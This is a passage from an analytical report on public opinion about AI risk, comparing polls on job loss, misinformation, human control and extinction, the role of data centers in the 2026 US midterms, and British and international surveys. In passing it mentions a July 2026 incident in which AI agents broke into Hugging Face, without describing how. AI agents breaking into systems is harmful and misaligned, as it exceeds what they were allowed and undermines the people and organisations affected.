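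A June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll found more worry about job loss than Quinnipiac did, but the two polls need not conflict, because Reuters/Ipsos asked about whole households, which can have several jobs to worry about. Konduparty reported for The American Bazaar that 53% of Americans worried AI could put them or another member of their household out of work. If people worried about each of two jobs independently, at Quinnipiac's rate of 30%, then 51% would worry about at least one of them. The close match is partly a coincidence, since households vary and a person who fears for one job probably fears for the other too.

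Beyond jobs, too, people worry more about AI's effects on the country or society than on themselves. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April 2026 Fox News poll in which 56% of registered voters said AI hurts job creation in the United States and 21% said it helps. Asked about their own lives, 30% said AI hurts, 26% said it helps and 43% said it makes no difference. Before reading about any specific concern, 55% of Clearer Thinking's participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society.

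Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes the same pattern in Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, conducted in the spring. AI harming the political process ranked third among all fears, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked much lower, though still in the top 25.

Most people who worry about jobs seem to be worried for the country, and many don't expect to be harmed themselves. This counts against the idea that extinction, which would affect everyone, ranks low because people worry only about what will affect their own lives.

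People also worry about harms they have not yet felt. Cognitive dependency was the second most common fear in Anthropic's survey, but heavy dependence on AI was apparently more common among people who did not worry about it. About a third of them said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a fifth of those who did worry.

The leading fears do all have a precedent in an older technology, as Anthropic points out. Machines have replaced workers before, smartphones have made people dependent, and social media has spread falsehoods, so people know these things can happen. Extinction has no such precedent, and someone who knows little about AI could reasonably consider it improbable for that reason alone. If that is why it ranks low, the rankings support the belief explanation, that people give catastrophic risk little attention because they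 think it unlikely. Asking people for both a probability and a level of worry for each harm would test this directly, but none of these surveys did so.

AI users follow the same general order of concerns. Anthropic found that people who use AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about all 20 harms, including job loss and rogue AI. Palm and colleagues also found less concern among people who used tools like ChatGPT more often. But in YouGov's April 2023 poll, frequent users were much more likely to be concerned about extinction than people who never used AI. These results may both be right, because Anthropic's heavy users are a narrow group, only about 6% of Americans and mostly early adopters of technology. Still, we can no longer assume that using AI makes people more afraid of it.

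### As many people want AI kept under control as want workers protected

AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, published in October, is the best evidence against the idea that people rank everyday harms above catastrophe. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting US workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave each goal that rating. Only about half of adults rated promoting innovation as highly, according to Fortune, so people were not simply approving of every goal.

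If this question measured the same thing as Anthropic's, human control should have ranked far below workers. One likely reason it didn't is that people can judge how important something is without thinking much about how probable it is. Most airline passengers would call it extremely important for an airport to have a fire crew ready, though few spend the flight worrying about a crash. Similarly, someone who thinks AI will probably never escape human control can still want the government to make sure it doesn't.

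Another reason is that "human control" can mean many things. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of Americans were unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, and 81% wanted both a human and an AI tool to read their medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate than a human. Those people want humans in charge, but neither answer is about catastrophe.

Clearer Thinking listed loss of control and superintelligence separately. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh, and its description was mostly about software choosing which ads and videos people see. Superintelligence, whose description included a warning about the end of life on earth, ranked six places lower. Many of the scores were close, so that difference may not be reliable. Still, some of AP-NORC's eight in ten were probably thinking of AI approving loans or medical treatments. That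 kind of gradual loss of control would be catastrophic only if people could never reverse it.

The tie may also depend on how AP-NORC reports the answers. It combines "extremely" and "very" important, and when one goal is already at about 80%, another has little room to score higher. If many more people called one of the two goals "extremely" important, the combined figure would not show the difference.

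The poll shows that people want the government to take both job losses and loss of control of AI seriously. It doesn't show that they fear losing control as much as they fear losing jobs. What people want from the government is arguably more relevant to policy than what they fear, since they can want protection from an outcome without being frightened of it.

### Harm by people and harm by AI itself

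When Quinnipiac asked people in September which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that AI would not harm humanity. Respondents to Anthropic's survey, which listed 20 harms, likewise worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than about AI "going rogue".

That split divides harms by their cause, so it doesn't separate everyday worries from fear of catastrophe. Misuse can be catastrophic, and some harms by autonomous agents are minor, such as sending an embarrassing email. Quinnipiac asked about harm "to humanity", which suggests something bigger than a stolen credit card, but didn't specify how big.

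In the same poll, many who chose misuse were also concerned about human survival. Because 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 52% were more concerned about people using it, at least 25% of Americans, almost half of those who chose misuse, must have given both answers.

Clearer Thinking's list has the same problem. Authoritarian control was third, concentration of power fifth and autonomous weapons sixth. All three can involve people using AI against other people, and any of them could be catastrophic at its worst. Government surveillance with facial recognition is already an everyday harm in some countries, but a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would be much closer to a permanent loss of control over the future. A researcher who counted only the superintelligence item as catastrophic would conclude that people hardly rank catastrophe at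 all, even though counting these three as well would put it near the top.

Specialists also tend to rank misuse first, both in the 2026 study of AI risk experts and in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of researchers. The public shares the experts' tendency to worry more about people misusing AI than about autonomous machines.

### The format can reverse the order

These are the surveys in which both an everyday harm and something close to catastrophe appeared:

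| Survey | What respondents did | Ranked highest | Closest item to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M., October 2025 | Rated 16 concerns after reading about each | Misinformation | Superintelligence, 13th |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Flagged any of 20 harms, then rated them | Job loss, 64% | Rogue AI destroying civilization, last at 27% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Rated concern about effects of technology | Misinformation, 84% | End of the human race, 41% |
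| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Rated how important each policy goal is | Human control and protecting workers, about 80% each | Human control, tied for first |

Jobs ranked first in one of these surveys and fourth in another, so the order of the everyday harms is unsettled. Outright catastrophe ranked low whenever pollsters asked what worried people. The only related item to rank at the top was the vaguer goal of keeping AI under human control.

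Some of this comes from how pollsters count answers. Imagine 100 voters who score their worry about three dangers from 0 to 10. Sixty worry most about job loss, giving it an 8, terrorists using AI a 7 and rogue AI a 6. The other forty worry most about rogue AI, giving it a 9, terrorists using AI a 7 and job loss a 4. A pollster who counts every score of 6 or more as "concerned" would report that all 100 are concerned about terrorists and rogue AI, but only 60 about job loss.

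If the pollster instead asks for the single greatest worry, job loss gets 60, rogue AI gets 40 and terrorists get none. In a straight choice between terrorists and rogue AI, terrorists win by 60 to 40. Nobody has changed their mind, but job loss ranks last by the first method and first when people name their single greatest worry.

Rating scales therefore favor dangers that worry everyone at least a little, while forced choices favor dangers that some people fear more than the other options. That is why 73% of respondents can be concerned about AI threatening human survival even though only 33% in the same poll choose autonomous AI over human misuse.

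Open questions also influence answers, because respondents can mention only what comes to mind. The closest thing to a large set of open answers from ordinary users is Anthropic's interview study of 81,000 Claude users around the world. Job loss and cognitive dependency were among their top fears, as in the American survey, so that survey's list of 20 harms is less likely to have created those fears. But Claude users are not representative of the public, and they were talking to an AI interviewer run by Anthropic. Asking a random national sample an open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you most about AI?", would be much more informative.

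### Is the order a mistake?

People asked how concerned they are about a harm may consider how likely it is or how bad it would be. Ranking by likelihood should put misinformation near the top, since it is already happening, and extinction near the bottom, while ranking by severity alone should reverse that order. Both readings of the question are sensible, but neither ranking shows how much people think society should spend on each problem.

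We can't call this ranking a mistake without knowing what odds people have in mind. Suppose a worker faces a 30% chance of losing her job to AI, which would cost her $100,000 in earnings. Her expected loss is $30,000. If she values her life at the $10 million that US policymakers use, a 0.3% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is equally bad for her. Considering only herself, she is right to worry more about her job if her chance of dying is lower than that, but harm to other people would give the catastrophe more weight.

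Survey estimates of the public's view fall on both sides of that line. Rethink Priorities found a median of 15% in 2023. At that probability, the catastrophe would cost her $1.5 million in expectation, or 50 times as much as losing her job, and ranking the job first would be a serious mistake. College graduates who answered in odds gave 1 in 30 million, which would make the expected cost about 33 cents.

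## Where does AI rank among the issues people vote on?

When Americans name the issues that matter most to them, AI ranks last or close to last. In October 2026, 1% told Gallup that technology was the country's most important problem. A few weeks later, opponents of data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems, won 40 of 41 local votes, and 56% of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote for Congress. These results are compatible because they measure different things, but none of them measures how many people vote out of fear of a catastrophe.

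### Pandemics and nuclear war hardly register either

Gallup found that 1% named "advancement of computers/technology" in October, the same share as in August and September and up from below 0.5% in May, June and July. This small rise is very weak evidence that the July break-in at Hugging Face made people more concerned about AI. Gallup (2026) reached 1,200 adults by phone in its July survey, so 1% is about a dozen people, and one or two extra answers can lift a category from "below 0.5%" to "1%". The share was also 1% in April, before the break-in. The category isn't limited to AI and could include complaints about children and phones.

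Gallup lets people name more than one problem. The July answers add up to 133%, or about 1.3 per person. Someone who thought first of rent could therefore have added AI, but almost nobody mentioned AI at all. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 10% immigration and 7% war in the Middle East.

The CAIS statement lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and few Americans name those dangers in Gallup's polls either. In October, 2% named war or the fear of it, a category far broader than nuclear war, and 1% named climate change or the environment. In July, fewer than 0.5% named diseases or viruses. Yet in a 2023 YouGov poll, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. AI's newness and its resemblance to science fiction are probably not the whole explanation for its low score, because few people name nuclear weapons, which are 80 years old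 and have destroyed two cities.

Unemployment scored no higher than AI in October, when only 1% named it, although 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. People may likewise believe AI could cause extinction even though only 1% named AI. So we can't tell from Gallup's result whether the gap is one of belief or of priority.

### The question picks up trouble that has already arrived

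Gallup's results for 2026 illustrate Wlezien's criticism that the answers depend on current conditions as well as on how much people care. In February, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named war in the Middle East. After the war with Iran began, the share rose to 5% in March and 8% in April, then fell to 3% by July. Mentions of fuel and oil prices rose from below 0.5% in February to 4% in May. Americans presumably already cared about war and gas prices in February, before the war began and gas became expensive.

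An AI catastrophe can't produce a rise like that until it happens. A smaller disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack that killed a few thousand people, would probably push technology far above 1% on Gallup's list. Without such a warning, the danger would stay near the bottom until it was too late for the ranking to matter, however seriously people took it.

Wlezien's point doesn't fully explain AI's low score. In his model, an issue is also a problem when people aren't getting the policy they want, and 64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast. For most people, then, AI is already a problem to some degree. Either they give it little weight, or prices and bad government are bigger problems for them, and Gallup's question can't distinguish between the two. Asking voters what affected a choice they have just made measures the weight they give an issue more directly, and pollsters could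 do that in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026.

### From 1% to 57% in one election

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. It is much less clear whether that opposition decided many votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The libertarian magazine Reason cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country.

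*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) has the best collection of the other results. It tracks the local votes and compares the Election Day surveys. The collection includes NBC's exit poll, the Associated Press's AP Voter Poll and a national survey of 1,952 registered voters that TrueDot.ai conducted and OpenAI paid for.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, post-election | What drove people's vote | AI, 1% (last) |
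| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centers, 3% |
| TrueDot.ai, October 29 | Most important issue in their vote | Data centers, 3% (14th of 15) |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Whether the issue was "crucial" | AI data centers, about 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, half the sample | Influence on their vote, after a yes-or-no question | Data centers, 33% |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Whether the issue was a crucial or major factor | AI and data centers, 56% |
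| TrueDot.ai, other half | Whether candidates' positions had "a lot" or "some" influence | Data centers, 57% |

OpenAI has an interest in a poll that makes data centers look unimportant to voters. But NBC, which has no such interest, also got 3% when it asked for a single top issue.

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. Asked to choose the single most important issue, about 4 in 10 named the economy and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 30% for all other issues, including immigration, health care, war, crime and AI.

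The exit poll, by contrast, let voters call as many issues important as they liked, and they did so for most of the issues. In NBC's results, 90% said government corruption was a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centers. Those figures add up to 382%, so the average voter gave that rating to almost four of the five issues. At least 46% of voters must have given it to both corruption and AI, so more than four-fifths of those who gave it to AI also gave it to corruption.

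The exit poll and the AP survey are closer than they appear. NBC's 56% combines the 23% who said "crucial" with the 33% who said "major", and the 23% is close to AP's "about 1 in 4". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. This may not be independent confirmation, because the television networks have long pooled their exit polling, and NBC and CBS reported the same 76% opposition to a local data center.

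TrueDot's experiment shows how much of a figure like 56% can come from how the question is asked. TrueDot randomly split its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only the people who said yes how much. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. The gap was 24 points, and with fewer than 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce one of more than about 5.

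Lundry's explanation is that many people will say an issue mattered somewhat when asked how much it mattered, but will say it didn't matter if they are first asked whether it did. That seems right, though the lower figure may be too low, because people who take surveys learn that saying "no" gets them out of follow-up questions. If the exit poll's 56% had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have been about 32%. The true share of voters for whom data centers mattered somewhat is probably between 32% and 56%.

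Voters can sincerely call an issue "crucial" without it changing their vote. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers can call them crucial and vote as she always has. Republicans are a more useful test, because President Trump promoted data centers, while 62% of Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed having one in their community. Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

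### One exception in 41 local votes

Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they could decide on them directly. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted one exception among 41 measures, while Reason counted two. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, supports the lower count, reporting that voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of the 41. Reason published its count the day after the election and probably had incomplete results.

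The number 47 also appears in two different counts. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's total for the year up to November 13, with 46 going against data centers. Lundry counted 47 measures on November 3 alone, apparently from a broader list, and 46 of those also went against data centers. The single exception in all the later counts was Harwood, North Dakota.

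The vote in Harwood, North Dakota, is weak evidence of support for AI. Voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have affected the data center that the developer Applied Digital is already building there, and the mayor, Blake Hankey, disputed that the vote was a referendum on data centers. Residents who supported the measure blamed much of its defeat on a campaign against it (Minot Daily News, 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*).

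The other results were rarely close. Lundry counted about 260,000 votes, 73% of them for restricting data centers. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning of 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

A tendency to vote yes can't explain these landslides, because voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, but rejected 13 that would have helped to build them.

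But the places that voted weren't a random sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and in towns like Wilmington residents had gathered signatures to force the vote, so opposition was already organized. Well under 1% of the people who voted nationally had one of these measures on their ballot. Polls suggest that other communities would have voted the same way, though perhaps by smaller margins. In May, seven in ten Americans told Gallup that they opposed an AI data center in their own community (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026).

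A local ballot measure also removes the competition between issues that keeps AI near the bottom of national rankings. A voter might oppose data centers but give the issue a weight of 1, compared with 10 for the cost of living and 8 for corruption. In a race for Congress, she votes on prices and corruption, and candidates' views on data centers matter to her only if they are otherwise tied. On a ballot measure about a data center, she can vote against it without giving up anything on prices or corruption. If three-quarters of a town felt as she does, the data center would lose by a landslide, even if nobody named it as the most important issue in a poll.

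So a 75% vote against a data center shows which side people are on, but little about how strongly they feel. The same is true of the majority support for slowing AI, although a ballot measure has consequences, unlike an answer to a pollster. Similarly, respondents to Cygnal's poll ranked AI last among the things that drove their vote, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

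### Electricity bills, water and who gets a say

The measures were about land, electricity and money, so people could vote on them without having an opinion about the future of AI. Several Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. In Clarksville, Arkansas, two measures scheduled for December 1 concerned up to $55 billion in bonds to finance data center projects.

When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid at 15% each and water use at 13%. In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites, 76% of Texas voters expected a new data center nearby to raise their electric bill. Trapnell also mentions noise from cooling systems and the land the buildings occupy. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before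 the midterms*, report an AP-NORC poll in which 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

Distrust was the other main source of the anger over data centers. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, linked the anger to long-standing distrust of big technology companies, especially social media platforms. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centers would be used to collect more personal information. Telling participants that data centers keep GPS and Netflix running did little to improve their opinion, because both already seemed to be working fine.

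Lundry concludes that this was an election about affordability, in which data centers were the part that voters could see and vote against. Reason called it a data center election in its headline, but it also thinks people's main concern is the price of electricity, and argues that anger about data centers feeds a wider anger about prices. A voter who blames a data center for her higher power bill will probably tell a pollster that her top issue is the cost of living, so questions about the top issue undercount the political effect of data centers. They don't undercount fear of AI in the same way, because her complaint is about the bill.

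Opposition to data centers rises as they get closer to home, which suggests that fear of AI itself isn't the main reason for it. A voter who thinks the models trained in a data center could kill everyone has as much to fear from a building in Texas as from one on her street. In a Stockton University poll reported by Lundry, New Jersey voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centers across the country, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. So at least a quarter of these voters opposed a data center in their own town without opposing data centers nationally, and fear of what AI might do to humanity can't explain that difference.

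A CNBC poll before the election, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), found a similar split among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, and 27% favored a pause. Only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home. So at least a quarter of these supporters wanted AI development to continue but wouldn't support a data center nearby.

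It is harder to tell why 40% in New Jersey opposed data centers anywhere in the country. Some may be afraid of AI, and others may be thinking of carbon emissions or the national grid. Persily believed that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers, and that AI executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had made those anxieties worse. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing AI was doing.

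### Candidates who ran against data centers

Many of the candidates who attacked data centers won. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. CBS News (2026) found in its exit poll that Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown.

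It is hard to tell how much data centers contributed to these wins, because Republicans lost across the country in a year when voters were unhappy about prices, corruption and a war. Newsweek rated members of Congress on their AI policies and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were AI "boosters". But its ratings also show that congressional Republicans in general lean toward supporting data centers. To show that being a booster made anyone lose a seat, Newsweek would have to compare those who lost with Republicans in similar districts who won.

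However, Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the ads no longer set anyone apart. Campaigns may instead have run the ads most in districts that were hard for Democrats to win. Either could produce the pattern even if the ads worked.

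*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Hart Research found battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points. Climate Power, the advocacy group that publicized the poll, has reason to want candidates to believe it. Voters may also prefer a party's position on an issue without voting for the party because of it.

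The AI industry's election spending doesn't seem to have achieved much. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding at its launch in August 2025. Its groups supported candidates of both parties, hoping to shape AI regulation. Chow reports that super PACs favoring AI, which can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates, struggled to turn their spending into victories. In South Carolina, Senator Darline Graham received $4.5 million in AI money and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose ads called her "Data Center Darline". Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers.

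Those ads show what professional campaigners thought would move people. Andrews accused Graham of caring more about the president's data center than about voters' living expenses. Brown's ad said that Husted had given away $2.5 billion to corporations and billionaires from out of state. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes how Paige Cognetti, in Pennsylvania, compared the technology companies to earlier businesses that had taken what they wanted and left a mess behind. Her opponent, Rob Bresnahan, was one of the Republicans who lost. All three candidates campaigned against rich companies and the politicians who help them, an old theme that works just as well against mines or chemical plants.

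### Did anyone vote on catastrophic risk?

None of the surveys described here asked voters whether the risk of an AI catastrophe had affected their choice. NBC's exit poll combined AI with data centers, and AP asked about AI data centers. The races above aren't evidence that catastrophic risk affected votes either, because the known campaign messages were about bills, tax breaks and corporate influence, though some people may still have voted on it.

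The polls suggest that such voters were rare. Cygnal's 1% includes everyone who said AI drove their vote, for whatever reason, and some of them were surely thinking of jobs. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who feared AI because they might lose the careers they were just starting.

A second estimate comes from TrueDot, which found that 3% of registered voters called data centers their most important issue. If those voters had the same mix of worries as everyone else, 15% of them, or 0.45% of registered voters (about 1 in 220), were mainly concerned about harms from AI. That category covers deepfakes and lost jobs as well as extinction. The assumption could easily be wrong, since people who care most about data centers may have unusual reasons. But even if all of them were worried about harms from AI, they would be only 3% of registered voters.

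Neither estimate covers people for whom catastrophe was a secondary reason. A voter might choose a candidate for her position on health care and also like her support for AI safety tests. TrueDot's experiment suggests that such people would be hard to count, because many would say catastrophic risk mattered if asked how much, but many of them would say it didn't if first asked whether it mattered at all. A fair test would list loss of human control over AI separately from data centers and jobs, and begin by asking whether it had affected the person's vote at all.

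## Does the same pattern appear outside the United States?

The same pattern appears in Britain. In 2024, 9% of British adults named AI when asked, without a list of options, what was most likely to make humanity extinct. In August 2026, 3% named AI or technology among the important issues facing the country. Evidence from elsewhere is patchier. People in most of the countries studied prefer AI rules that put safety first, and technology isn't among the most commonly named national problems worldwide. But in one 15-country survey, over a third of people put AI among their top concerns for the next five years.

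### What Britons fear and what they want fixed

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a Rethink Priorities survey that asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. In results weighted to match the adult population, climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. AI, at 9%, was about level with natural disasters and well behind asteroids and other cosmic events, at 25%.

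People choose AI more often when they see it on a list. In 2023, YouGov let Britons pick up to three causes from a list, and 17% picked AI, almost the same as the 16% of Americans who did so in 2025. The list didn't raise the figures for climate change, pandemics or asteroids, which were all lower in YouGov's poll, partly because people used only about two of their three choices. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people don't think of AI until they see it, so some of the 17% may have had no settled fear of it. They also suggest that others think of AI but worry about sounding silly, which would mean the 9% is too low.

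Open-ended questions give low figures in other countries too. Elsey and Moss cite research by the Existential Risk Observatory in which about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

The polling firm Ipsos runs a monthly survey that is the closest British equivalent of Gallup's most-important-problem question. Its *Issues Index August 2026* (2026) covers 995 adults surveyed on August 5–11, a few weeks after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. About five of them (1% after rounding) called AI or technology the most important issue facing Britain, while 24% said immigration. Ipsos also asked what other issues were important, and including those answers raised the figure for AI or technology to 3%.

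People gave about three answers each in both the Ipsos survey and the one by Elsey and Moss, so the results are roughly comparable:

| Danger | Named as a likely cause of extinction, 2024 | Named as an important issue facing Britain, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 13% (includes pollution and the environment) |
| Nuclear weapons | 42% (includes other weapons of mass destruction) | 1% |
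| Pandemics | 37% | 0% |
| AI | 9% | 3% (includes other technology) |

Britons seldom name nuclear weapons or pandemics as national issues, though many list them as likely causes of extinction. The gap is smaller for AI, probably because people also have everyday reasons to mention it, such as jobs. Some of the 11% who named defence, foreign affairs or terrorism may have had nuclear war in mind. The pattern still resembles Gallup's American results, and neither set of results shows whether people doubt these risks or just give them lower priority.

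Few Britons choose AI as a top political issue, even when a poll lists it as an option. YouGov's *iNHouse Survey Results* (2026), from a January poll of 2,121 British adults for the communications agency iNHouse, shows that 5% chose "Technology and AI" among their top three issues, compared with 54% for the cost of living and 16% for the environment.

Only 1% of people who supported Reform UK, a right-wing party that campaigns against immigration, chose technology and AI in that poll. Yet Elsey and Moss had found that Reform voters tended to be the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction. They suspect this was because Reform voters seldom named climate change, which left one of their choices free. On YouGov's list of issues, 90% of Reform supporters used one of their three choices on immigration. The three-choice limit could therefore explain both results.

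Some of Britain's anxiety about AI probably shows up in polls as concern about other issues, such as employment. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) surveyed 3,510 adults in June 2026 and found that nearly half of those under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk. Among all adults, 54% called employment an important issue, up from 31% two years earlier, and AI may be part of the reason. The share who saw more risks than benefits in AI also rose, from 25% in August 2024 to 38%. As in America, many people worried about everyday harms. 81% of adults thought AI could make it hard to tell whether news is fake, and 77% thought it could use their personal data without consent.

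### 107 countries and no category for technology

For *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asked people in 107 countries an open question about the most important problem facing their country. It surveyed a random sample of at least about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025, and sorted most of the answers into 12 categories. In the median country, 23% named the economy, 10% work, 8% politics and government, and 7% safety and security.

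None of the 12 categories covers technology. The media has its own category with less than 1% of answers, so technology probably had even fewer. Gallup may also have counted some answers about AI under work or among the answers that fit no category, which made up 16% in the United States and Canada.

The low score for technology is only weak evidence that people dismiss the danger, since the environment and climate change together reached just 3%. As in the American polls, respondents mostly named problems they already faced. In Ukraine, 83% named safety and security, and no other problem reached 10%. In Malawi, a third named affording food or shelter. The interviews also ended before the events of 2026, so they can't show whether those events changed people's answers.

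A more recent Ipsos survey can't answer the question either, because AI wasn't among the options. For *What Worries the World* (2026), Ipsos asked 24,032 people in 30 countries in March and April to choose their three greatest worries from a list of 18. The list still included Covid-19, which 2% chose. Ipsos added military conflict between nations only in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If Ipsos treats AI the same way, it will add AI only after something has gone badly wrong.

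### When people look five years ahead

The main evidence that people do not treat AI as a low priority comes from a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, the firm that ran the September poll for Politico. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Many respondents said AI that "takes control" was a major source of anxiety, although job losses and misuse were also among the most common fears.

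That result is more than ten times the 3% that Ipsos found in Britain, one of the 15 countries. The five-year horizon probably explains more of the gap than the use of a list does. Asking about the future also made a difference for global warming in Yeager and colleagues' experiment. People who rank concerns presumably see AI on a list, while Ipsos respondents have to think of it themselves, but YouGov's British respondents also had AI on a list and only 5% chose it.

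Five years is soon, so this counts against one form of the belief explanation, in which people ignore AI because they expect trouble only in the distant future. However, GZERO Media doesn't report how many of those who ranked AI highly were thinking of catastrophe instead of jobs.

Concern also varies by country. People in the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better, followed by those in France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. The pattern of high concern but low priority may therefore occur mainly in rich countries, since people in some poorer ones seem less concerned.

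Trust in regulators may explain part of the difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compares surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more skeptical. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports how much people in 25 countries trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. But trusting a regulator is different from wanting regulation, because someone can want strict rules and doubt that the government will write good ones.

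Australians and Americans have similar views on the pace of AI. Almost two-thirds of Australians think it is moving too fast, according to Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), compared with 64% of Americans in AP-NORC's September poll. The Australian summary deserves some caution because the campaign favors guardrails and claims that "most" Australians think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, though its own figure is 46%. The top concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse.

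### Choosing between rules in seven countries

The most informative international evidence on policy comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a study by two political scientists based in Sweden. In this conjoint experiment, respondents chose between packages of rules with randomly varied features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. In December 2025, 14,239 adults took part through online panels, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

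Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. On average, they also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones.

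The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so it couldn't affect the choice. To produce a 12-point gap overall, the gap in the other 57% must have been about 21 points, or roughly 60% to 40% in favor of safety. That is still much closer than in the Fox News poll, where 8 in 10 American voters chose a careful approach over rapid advancement. The proposals' other two features may have led some people to choose the one aimed at innovation, while the Fox News voters had only one thing to decide.

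The countries differed considerably:

| Country | Safety over innovation | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Strong | Governments | International |
| Germany | Strong | Governments | International |
| United States | Strong | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Somewhat weaker | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
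| India | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Not statistically significant | Governments | National |

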